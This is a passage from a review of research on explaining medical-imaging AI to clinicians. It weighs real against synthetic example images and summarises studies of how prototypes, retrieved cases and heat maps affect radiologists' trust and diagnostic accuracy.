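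Two radiologists who checked the test images found visible lesions that had no box around them. The collection's guidelines assume that each lesion extends through a quarter of the slices on either side of its marked centre, which isn't always accurate. Many of the search network's apparent false alarms were real findings, such as unmarked lesions, cysts and lymph nodes. When Berti and colleagues counted these as correct, one version's precision (the share of its detections that were right) rose from 0.32 to 0.56.

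The researchers used the same guidelines to choose slices for ProtoPNet. A training image could therefore be labelled "cancer", based on the patient's correct record, even if the lesion was barely visible or absent in that slice.

A wrong label does more harm when a doctor is shown a single case than when the doctor is shown a class average. In a class of 300 scans, one mislabelled scan contributes only 1/300 of the average, but if it is the nearest scan to a patient's, it may be the only one the doctor sees. With a real case, the doctor might find the mistake by opening the pathology report, whereas a synthetic image has no report to check.

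Even a perfect record confirms only what happened to the earlier patient. It doesn't show that the two lesions are alike in a way that matters, or that the example reflects how the classifier reached its decision.

### Synthetic scans that look real

The third premise depends mainly on whether doctors would notice wrong anatomy in a sharp synthetic image. Most studies instead measure whether doctors can tell that the image is synthetic, which is a simpler question.

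In 2026, Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams of the University of Edinburgh published a test in which 182 radiologists judged 20 synthetic images and ten real ones. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images*, the radiologists recognised 75.0% of the synthetic images and 83.4% of the real ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They classified 91% of X-rays correctly but only 70% of CT scans. For the most convincing synthetic scan, a head CT, 24% of answers were correct. They were about equally confident about synthetic and real images. Years of experience made no difference, but a relevant specialism helped slightly.

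Radiologists did much worse in a study by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*. The researchers gave two general-purpose image generators the findings from 320 real radiology reports and asked them to draw matching chest X-rays. Four radiologists recognised 56.1% of the images drawn from text alone as synthetic. They recognised only 34.0% when the generator also received an X-ray of a healthy person of the same sex and similar age and added the disease to it. They wrongly called 7.6% of real X-rays synthetic, so they tended to assume an image was real.

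Two smaller tests also suggest that radiologists have difficulty telling generated images from real ones. In *MAM-E*, which generates mammograms with diffusion models, a radiologist with 30 years of experience did no better than chance at separating synthetic images from real ones (an AUC of 0.49). In *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection*, 16 radiologists rated real brain scans as only marginally more realistic than generated ones. They also disagreed about whether some real scans without known disease looked healthy.

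Doctors evidently can't reliably detect synthetic images by eye. That matters for fraud and for contaminated medical records, but an explanation can label its images as synthetic. Realism is also a poor guide to accuracy. A generated X-ray may look authentic but show the fluid around a lung in an impossible place, and an obviously artificial one may still show the disease correctly. None of these tests measured whether a synthetic image led a doctor to a wrong diagnosis.

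A study by Mickael Tordjman and colleagues gives more direct evidence that synthetic images can show misleading anatomy. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) reports that 17 radiologists examined 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic. Only 41% of the radiologists noticed anything artificial before they knew the study's purpose. Once they knew, they classified 75% of the images correctly. Tordjman says that synthetic X-rays often look "too perfect", with overly smooth bones, unnaturally straight spines and very symmetrical lungs. Fractures tend to look unusually clean and often affect only one side of the bone. If a system used such an image as its example of a typical fracture, a doctor might come to expect real fractures to look tidier than they do.

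Maglalang Israel, Gedde and Fernandez-Quilez (2026), in *Technically Plausible but Clinically Misleading?*, tested the risk of misinterpretation with one radiologist and 50 pairs of synthetic prostate MRI scans. A diffusion model generated one scan in each pair from the patient's age and level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood marker that helps doctors estimate cancer risk. A model generated the other scan without any information about the patient. The radiologist saw the age and PSA level with each pair, but did not know how the researchers had produced the scans.

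The radiologist judged the personalised scan more plausible in 76% of pairs. Its median score for anatomical consistency was 5 out of 7, against 3 for the other scan. But in 36% of pairs, the radiologist also thought the personalised scan carried a greater risk of misinterpretation. Some scans contained small, distinct features that looked like clinical findings, even though a tumour's location can't be determined from age and PSA. Those features were more persuasive because the scans suited the patient's details.

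This is the best support for the third premise, because it suggests how greater realism could make an image more misleading. The same could happen when a diffusion model generates a classifier's prototype. But the pilot had only one radiologist, who rated the risk of error instead of making diagnoses. Both scans in each pair were synthetic, so the results don't show that real scans would have been safer.

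### Real patches that radiologists did not recognise

Berti and colleagues also asked their two radiologists to rate ProtoPNet's explanations from 1 to 5. Every prototype the radiologists saw was a real patch from a biopsied patient's scan. The table shows how many items each radiologist scored 3 or higher, which the researchers counted as acceptable.

| What the radiologists rated | Items | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Average score |
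|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical significance of benign prototypes | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3.4 |
| Clinical significance of malignant prototypes | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Similarity between a patch and its prototype | 22 | 14 | 10 | 2.85 |
| Trust in the classification, given the explanation | 22 | 13 | 7 | 2.55 |

Being real was clearly not enough to make these patches meaningful to the radiologists. The malignant prototypes did worst, and the second radiologist found none of them clinically significant. One of the two radiologists said that parts of the explanations didn't fit the signs radiologists learn to look for, and wondered whether the computer was reading a different range of greys.

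The result may be partly due to the network. It had little training data, and its balanced accuracy was only 0.70, although an ordinary ResNet-18 reached just 0.64. A better network might have found better patches. The radiologists also saw image fragments without the patients' histories, so their ratings measure the value of real pixels but not of a medical record.

Earlier work from the same research group received a more favorable assessment. *Human-Aligned Deep Learning* (Carloni, 2025) describes a ProtoPNet for breast masses in ordinary mammograms. An expert radiologist assessed the quality of the prototypes, the clinical validity of their matches and the relevance of the overall explanations. Carloni concludes that the explanations agree with a radiologist's viewpoint. The mammogram network was somewhat more accurate, with an AUC of 0.72 compared with 0.66 for tomosynthesis, which may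 have contributed to the better assessment. The difference could also come from the raters' personal standards, since there were so few raters.

### Privacy changes what counts as a real case

Showing one patient's scan to explain another patient's diagnosis can expose the first patient's medical information. *Towards Privacy-preserving Explanations in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) argues that developers must protect patients' identities before using their images as explanations. It sets three requirements for an image altered to hide the patient's identity: intelligibility, privacy and explanatory evidence. The last is easy to lose, because the alteration can also change the lesion. Only one of the deep-learning privacy methods the paper discusses is designed to preserve the features relevant to the medical task.

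In *Anonymizing medical case-based explanations through disentanglement*, Montenegro and Cardoso (2023) try to meet all these requirements with a network that learns separate sets of features for a patient's identity and medical characteristics. Training swaps some features and preserves the rest to make the two sets independent. A second model creates a synthetic identity to replace the patient's own. They report that the resulting images are realistic and keep their original medical content.

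The anonymised image keeps a real patient's medical features, so it can keep the diagnosis too, but a generator has redrawn it to show a person who doesn't exist. The worry about misleading anatomy therefore applies here as well. The same network can also swap the medical features and keep the identity, which produces a counterfactual image of the patient with a different condition. Because the network can alter either, a developer would need to check that anonymisation has preserved the lesion.

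Privacy also weakens the second premise. A record that doctors can open and check identifies the patient, while an anonymous record gives them less to check. One compromise would be to show the scan with a short summary, such as the patient's age range, biopsy result and outcome. Staff at the patient's own hospital might have permission to see more, but a company selling the system to other hospitals could hardly include full records. Bektaş and Gönen's preference for displaying real patients is therefore hardest to satisfy when a model moves between hospitals. They themselves recommend synthetic data from diffusion models as a way for institutions to share medical data without compromising privacy.

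### Rare diseases and memorable cases

Some patients have no good match among the available real cases. If a disease appears in one scan out of 5,000, a collection of 10,000 scans will contain two examples on average and has a 14% chance of containing none. Any examples it does contain may differ from the new patient in age, stage of disease or type of scan. Published case reports can supply more real examples, and Shmueli and colleagues' image pairs show that researchers can collect them on a large scale.

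A generator could supply synthetic examples instead, but one trained on only two cases of a disease has little basis for producing a third. A system could also warn the doctor when it finds no similar case. To detect this, Innani and colleagues recommend trust scores, which measure how far a new case lies from labelled examples in latent space. They say each hospital and type of scanner needs its own threshold. For a rare disease, such a warning may be more useful than a real case with little resemblance to the patient's or a synthetic case made to match it closely.

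The opposite problem occurs when a close match exists but is misleading. Suppose that ten of the 100 past scans most like a patient's were malignant, including the closest one. A display with one example would show a cancer, although 90% of similar lesions were benign. Neighbours influenced participants in Glasgow and colleagues' study even on familiar photographs, and a real cancer with a known outcome might well influence a doctor more.

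The best reason to prefer a prototype to a single retrieved case is that a typical image or an average of many cases reduces the risk of one case being too memorable. Developers can also reduce this risk while keeping the real case, by showing the outcomes of all 100 similar patients beside it. Synthetic images can be too memorable as well. The dangers that Maglalang Israel and colleagues identified include anchoring, in which a plausible feature has too much influence because it seems to suit the patient.

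### Liking an example and benefiting from it

Radiologists' opinions of examples are mildly favourable. In the 2024 survey, Gallée and colleagues asked six radiologists what would make an AI system trustworthy. Five mentioned extensive performance testing, and four mentioned explanations. After assessing 36 lung nodules with Proto-Caps, three said that its prototypes had helped them determine malignancy, and five said the same of its attribute scores. Four said that the prototypes made their work easier, and three said the same of the scores. One comment was that examples can draw attention back to parts of a finding that a radiologist had overlooked.

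With six people, these differences of one or two answers mean little. The answers also can't show a preference for real examples over synthetic ones, because every prototype in the survey was real. A radiologist can also find an example helpful without diagnosing more accurately. In the same study, the full explanations were associated with better diagnoses when the network was right and worse ones when it was wrong.

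None of the studies described here compares the diagnoses of clinicians shown real cases with those of clinicians shown synthetic examples. In the tests of realism, participants judged where images came from. Maglalang Israel and colleagues compared two kinds of synthetic scan, and Berti and colleagues collected opinions only about real patches. A direct comparison would use the same patients and classifier for every group, change only the example beside each scan, and check the diagnoses against biopsy results. It would also need many patients whose scans the classifier gets wrong, because a convincing example is most dangerous when it supports a mistake.

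## What examples do to doctors' diagnoses

A few studies have measured how examples affect doctors' diagnoses. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following a classifier's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) recommend much the same goal, which they call "appropriate trust", in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. They reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals, and found that explanations could increase trust in wrong recommendations, so raising trust in general is a poor aim.

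### Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice

Suppose a classifier labels 100 lesion scans as benign or malignant and gets 80 right. Three doctors use its advice in different ways:

| Doctor | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 |
| Careful | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 84 |
| Suspicious | 56 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 72 |

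The suspicious doctor catches the most errors but makes the fewest correct diagnoses. The ranking by correct diagnoses depends on how often the advice is wrong. If the classifier got only 50 scans right and the doctors followed and rejected advice at the same rates as before, the careful and suspicious doctors would each make 75 correct diagnoses. Researchers often include far more wrong advice than doctors would see in practice, because otherwise they would need many more cases to see how doctors handle it. Overall accuracy in such a study is a poor guide to accuracy in a clinic, so it helps to report doctors' accuracy separately for right and wrong advice.

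Neither rate is proof that the advice changed a diagnosis, since a doctor who agrees with correct advice might have reached the same diagnosis alone. Researchers can tell agreement from reliance by recording each doctor's diagnosis before showing the advice and counting how often it changes. When there are more than two possible diagnoses, a doctor can also reject wrong advice and still make a wrong diagnosis.

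### Examples shown with a verdict

The 2024 survey of six radiologists by Gallée and colleagues included a diagnostic test as well as opinion questions. The radiologists rated the malignancy of 36 lung nodules with help from Proto-Caps, the network that scores visual attributes and illustrates them with real nodules. For 12 nodules they saw only its malignancy prediction, for another 12 they also saw its attribute scores, and for the last 12 they saw the prototype images as well. The network was wrong about half of the nodules.

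When the network was right, the radiologists became more accurate with more explanation, and they did best with scores and prototype images together. When it was wrong, the scores alone made little difference, but adding the images made the radiologists less accurate than they were with the prediction alone. They were fairly confident in the network's correct predictions however much explanation they saw, but their confidence in its wrong predictions tended to rise with more explanation.

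A good explanation should do the opposite, but the evidence is limited. Gallée and colleagues plot the accuracies without giving figures. Each radiologist judged only about six right and six wrong predictions per display, so a single nodule could move one person's accuracy by 17 percentage points. Each display also had its own set of nodules, and one set may have been harder. The radiologists worked from a single slice with fixed contrast and no patient history, whereas they normally scroll through a three-dimensional scan. Gallée and colleagues suspect that this made them less confident and easier to persuade.

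The radiologists said little that hinted at the problem. They treated the explanations as a second opinion and said the prototypes helped them understand how the network had reached its answer. Three of the six thought such explanations would help beginners, though the group also saw a risk that beginners would rely on them too heavily.

Even if the pattern is real, the images might not do harm overall. Proto-Caps' malignancy predictions are right about 93% of the time by its developers' measure. At that rate, images that raised doctors' accuracy by one point when the network was right would raise it overall unless they lowered it by more than 13 points when the network was wrong. However, this calculation treats all errors as equally serious, and one reason to keep a doctor involved is to catch the 7% of cases the network gets wrong.

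Prinster and colleagues ran a much larger randomised study, published in *Radiology* in 2024. They analysed the diagnoses of 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from a supposed AI assistant. The advice was wrong for two X-rays, chosen at random, and right for the other six. One group saw a box around the region that supposedly informed the advice. The other saw the patient's X-ray beside an example of the suggested diagnosis, with a note that the system had found the two similar.

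The assistant was simulated, and three expert radiologists, rather than a classifier, prepared the comparison images to imitate a good system. The images were classic examples of the diagnosis when the stated confidence was high (80% to 94%) and subtler examples when it was lower (65% to 79%). The study calls these images "global" explanations, although each one explained a single patient's result. The study tests the effect of well-chosen comparison images on doctors, but it can't show whether a trained network would choose equally good ones.

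| Measure | Box on the X-ray | Comparison image | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses with right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% | Yes |
| Correct diagnoses with wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% | No |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 s | 22.7 s | Yes, for all advice together |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 s | 23.5 s | Yes, for all advice together |

Physicians who saw comparison images made less use of correct advice. They were 2.5 points more accurate when the advice was wrong, but that difference could easily be due to chance, and the study had only 429 diagnoses with wrong advice, compared with 1,306 with correct advice. Even if the difference were real, comparison images would improve overall accuracy only if at least three quarters of the advice were wrong.

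Two of the eight X-rays account for much of the 7.5-point gap. When the advice about a rib fracture was correct, 64% of physicians who saw a box gave the correct diagnosis, compared with 46% of those who saw a comparison image. For a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, the figures were 97% and 80%. Across the other six X-rays, the gap was 3.7 points. A fracture may be a thin line on one rib, so a box probably helps by showing where to look. A comparison image shows what a fracture looks like in another patient, but that fracture may be on a different rib.

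So the result may have more to do with marking a location than with using examples. A part-prototype network such as ProtoPNet would mark a region on both images, and lay users judged bird labels better when the display marked the matching patches. Prinster and colleagues did not test marked comparison images. They also had no group that saw the advice without an explanation, so the comparison images may have helped, hurt or made no difference compared with the advice alone.

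Boxes also had a drawback. Prinster and colleagues measured what they call simple trust, which is high when a physician quickly aligns the diagnosis with the advice. Simple trust was higher with boxes than with comparison images, whether the advice was right or wrong. Physicians spent about four seconds longer with a comparison image, so they might have been doing useful checking, but any such checking did not produce a detectable gain when the advice was wrong.

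When the advice was right, the advantage of boxes over examples also depended on the physician's experience and the system's stated confidence. Radiologists did significantly better with boxes only when confidence was low, and the other physicians only when it was high. Radiologists therefore showed no clear difference between a precise box and a classic example, but they did worse with a subtle example than with a loose box. The type of example and the confidence figure changed together, so the study can't separate their effects. Three quarters of the physicians were still in residency, so specialists with long experience might respond differently.

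However, the type of explanation had no significant effect on how useful the physicians found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses.

### Examples in place of a verdict

Doctors can accept a system's verdict without much thought. In *Never tell me the odds*, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues removed the verdict and showed only similar cases. They asked 16 orthopaedists, ten spine specialists and six residents, to look for vertebral fractures in 18 X-rays. The doctors gave their own diagnosis first. The system then used cosine similarity to retrieve three X-rays with known diagnoses: the two most similar cases that shared the doctor's diagnosis and the most similar case with the opposite diagnosis. The doctor then gave a final diagnosis.

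Cabitza and colleagues call this a "pro-hoc" explanation because it replaces advice instead of following it. They class it as "frictional AI", their name for systems that deliberately make the user do some of the thinking. The design might curb over-reliance because the doctor commits to a diagnosis before seeing any help and has no machine answer to copy afterwards. Each display also contains a case with the opposite diagnosis, which gives the doctor a reason to look again.

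The table shows how the diagnoses changed. The counts for the two groups follow from the rates that Cabitza and colleagues report.

| Group | Diagnoses | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 180 | 10 | 2 | 76.1% | 80.6% |
| Residents | 108 | 1 | 3 | 83.3% | 81.5% |
| All | 288 | 11 | 5 | 78.8% | 80.9% |

The overall gain of 2.1 points is encouraging at best, because it was not statistically significant (p = 0.53). The test used treats the diagnoses before and after as unrelated, which makes a real effect harder to detect. A fairer test looks only at the 16 diagnoses that changed, 11 for the better and 5 for the worse. If each change were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 21% of the time.

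After seeing similar cases, doctors kept their first diagnosis 272 times out of 288, and 50 of their 61 initial errors remained. The specialists, who had started with lower accuracy than the residents, got nearly all the benefit. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that the residents may have tried harder at first, since they took about 15% longer over the task, and then become reluctant to change their answers. The residents still rated the similar cases as more useful than the specialists did.

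The study can't show whether the design curbed over-reliance. The system gave these doctors no verdict, so they had no wrong advice to accept. Testing for over-reliance would require a second group of doctors who did receive a verdict, so that the researchers could compare how often each group made errors because of the system.

The retrieved cases could still mislead doctors. One X-ray showed a fracture that was hard to see, and the most similar cases retrieved had no fracture. Another X-ray showed no fracture, but the most similar case had one. Cabitza and colleagues consider a missed fracture the more serious risk, because a false alarm would usually lead to a further scan that corrects it.

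The display also favours the doctor's initial diagnosis. In the six-scan example, a doctor who first called the query benign would see B2, B3 and M1, while one who called it malignant would see M1, M2 and B2. Each would see two cases that support their diagnosis and one that contradicts it. M1 is by far the nearest scan, but the first doctor would not know that unless the screen also showed the distances. Doctors cannot copy the machine's answer from this display, but it may reinforce their own mistakes. After seeing the cases, doctors became more confident about twice as often as they became less confident.

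*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, a larger dermatology project by Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, compared similar images directly with other kinds of support. In an online game designed to attract many experts, readers diagnosed pigmented skin lesions first without support and then with the output of one kind of neural network. The output came in three forms: a probability for each possible diagnosis, a single probability that the lesion was malignant, and retrieved similar images.

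In *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, the research team reports that the list of probabilities improved doctors' accuracy, but similar images and the single probability of malignancy did not. Diagnoses based on retrieved skin images can be about as accurate as a network's own probabilities, so the similar images probably contained useful information, but doctors had to extract it themselves. A list of probabilities gives them that information directly. It also suits the task of choosing among several diagnoses, whereas a probability of malignancy can't distinguish two benign conditions.

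The orthopaedists' result is consistent with this, since similar cases without a verdict changed their accuracy only a little. But the skin-cancer comparison offered examples and a list of probabilities as alternatives, so neither result shows that examples are useless when added to such a list. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of skin-lesion imaging, adds that the benefit in the Tschandl study varied with the clinicians' experience and with how the system presented its advice. As with any verdict, there is also a risk that readers will follow a list of probabilities when it is wrong.

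### What the 2026 review makes of examples

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view of examples in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* They reviewed 51 studies, published up to November 2025, in which clinicians assessed explanations of AI for medical images. Thirty-seven studies used heat maps or other methods that assign importance to parts of the input, and 11 used some form of example. They conclude that examples gave the most consistently positive results and showed particular promise against over-reliance on AI. They suggest this is because examples make clinicians compare alternatives, while heat maps only require them to look.

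The explanation is plausible, but the evidence behind it is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The review describes the orthopaedists' gain from 78.8% to 80.9% as significant, although Cabitza and colleagues report that it was not. It also says that the design worked without making doctors complacent, which the study could not test. Finally, it includes the Proto-Caps study in the evidence against heat maps because the explanations raised confidence in wrong predictions. Those explanations were attribute scores and prototype images, and the review itself classifies prototypes as examples, so the study is evidence against examples instead.

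The strongest evidence the review offers for examples comes from Mertes and colleagues (2022), who randomly assigned 118 people to see counterfactuals or one of two kinds of heat map. Counterfactuals did better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, and a counterfactual is an altered version of the input image rather than another patient's case, so the result has little bearing on whether a real scan helps a radiologist.

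The review by Ud Din and colleagues does not include the study by Prinster and colleagues. The reviewers excluded another large experiment because people, not an AI system, had designed its explanations, and the same rule would exclude the Prinster study. The rule is reasonable for judging working systems, but it leaves out the largest direct comparison described here between example images and marked regions, which is also the least favourable to examples.

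Most of the reviewed studies were small. Thirty-three of the 51 had ten clinicians or fewer, and the review rates about 60% as having a high risk of bias. Explanations also did better on measures of opinion than on measures of safety. They increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it explicitly. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions, and only two of those found that they did.

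Both studies came from Cabitza's research group. One was the study of similar cases for vertebral fractures. The other, from 2025, tested a "judicial" protocol, which presents evidence for and against a diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues report that the protocol improved diagnostic accuracy and brought clinicians' trust in the system closer to what was warranted. The study tests the same basic idea of showing doctors alternatives, but its ten participants are too few to settle the question.

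Two other trials from 2025 show that adding explanation doesn't reliably make AI safer to use. In a breast-cancer study by Rezaeian and colleagues, 28 clinicians became less accurate as the system added detail about its confidence and the tumour's location. Bergomi and colleagues deliberately included wrong predictions and found that their ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, whichever explanation they saw. Neither trial tested prototypes or retrieved cases, so they show only that over-reliance isn't limited to explanations that use examples.

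A study of brain tumours by Jin and colleagues (2024), also in the review, gives some idea of how much any explanation can add to a network's prediction. The 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate without help, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, so the prediction accounted for nearly all of the gain. To show what examples contribute, a study would need the same three conditions, with examples in place of the heat map. None of the studies of prototypes or retrieved cases above included all three. The Proto-Caps study didn't test radiologists without the network's prediction, and the orthopaedists weren't shown any predictions.

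Broader reviews also report mixed results. Jackson and colleagues could compare clinicians' performance with and without an explanation in 13 studies, of which five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that performance got worse. Three studies found that explanations were more likely to harm performance when the system was wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another scoping review, reports that clinicians' trust matched the system's competence in 11 of 57 studies. Three of those 11 still reported over-reliance or a related bias, particularly when clinicians found the explanations very reassuring or were short of time.
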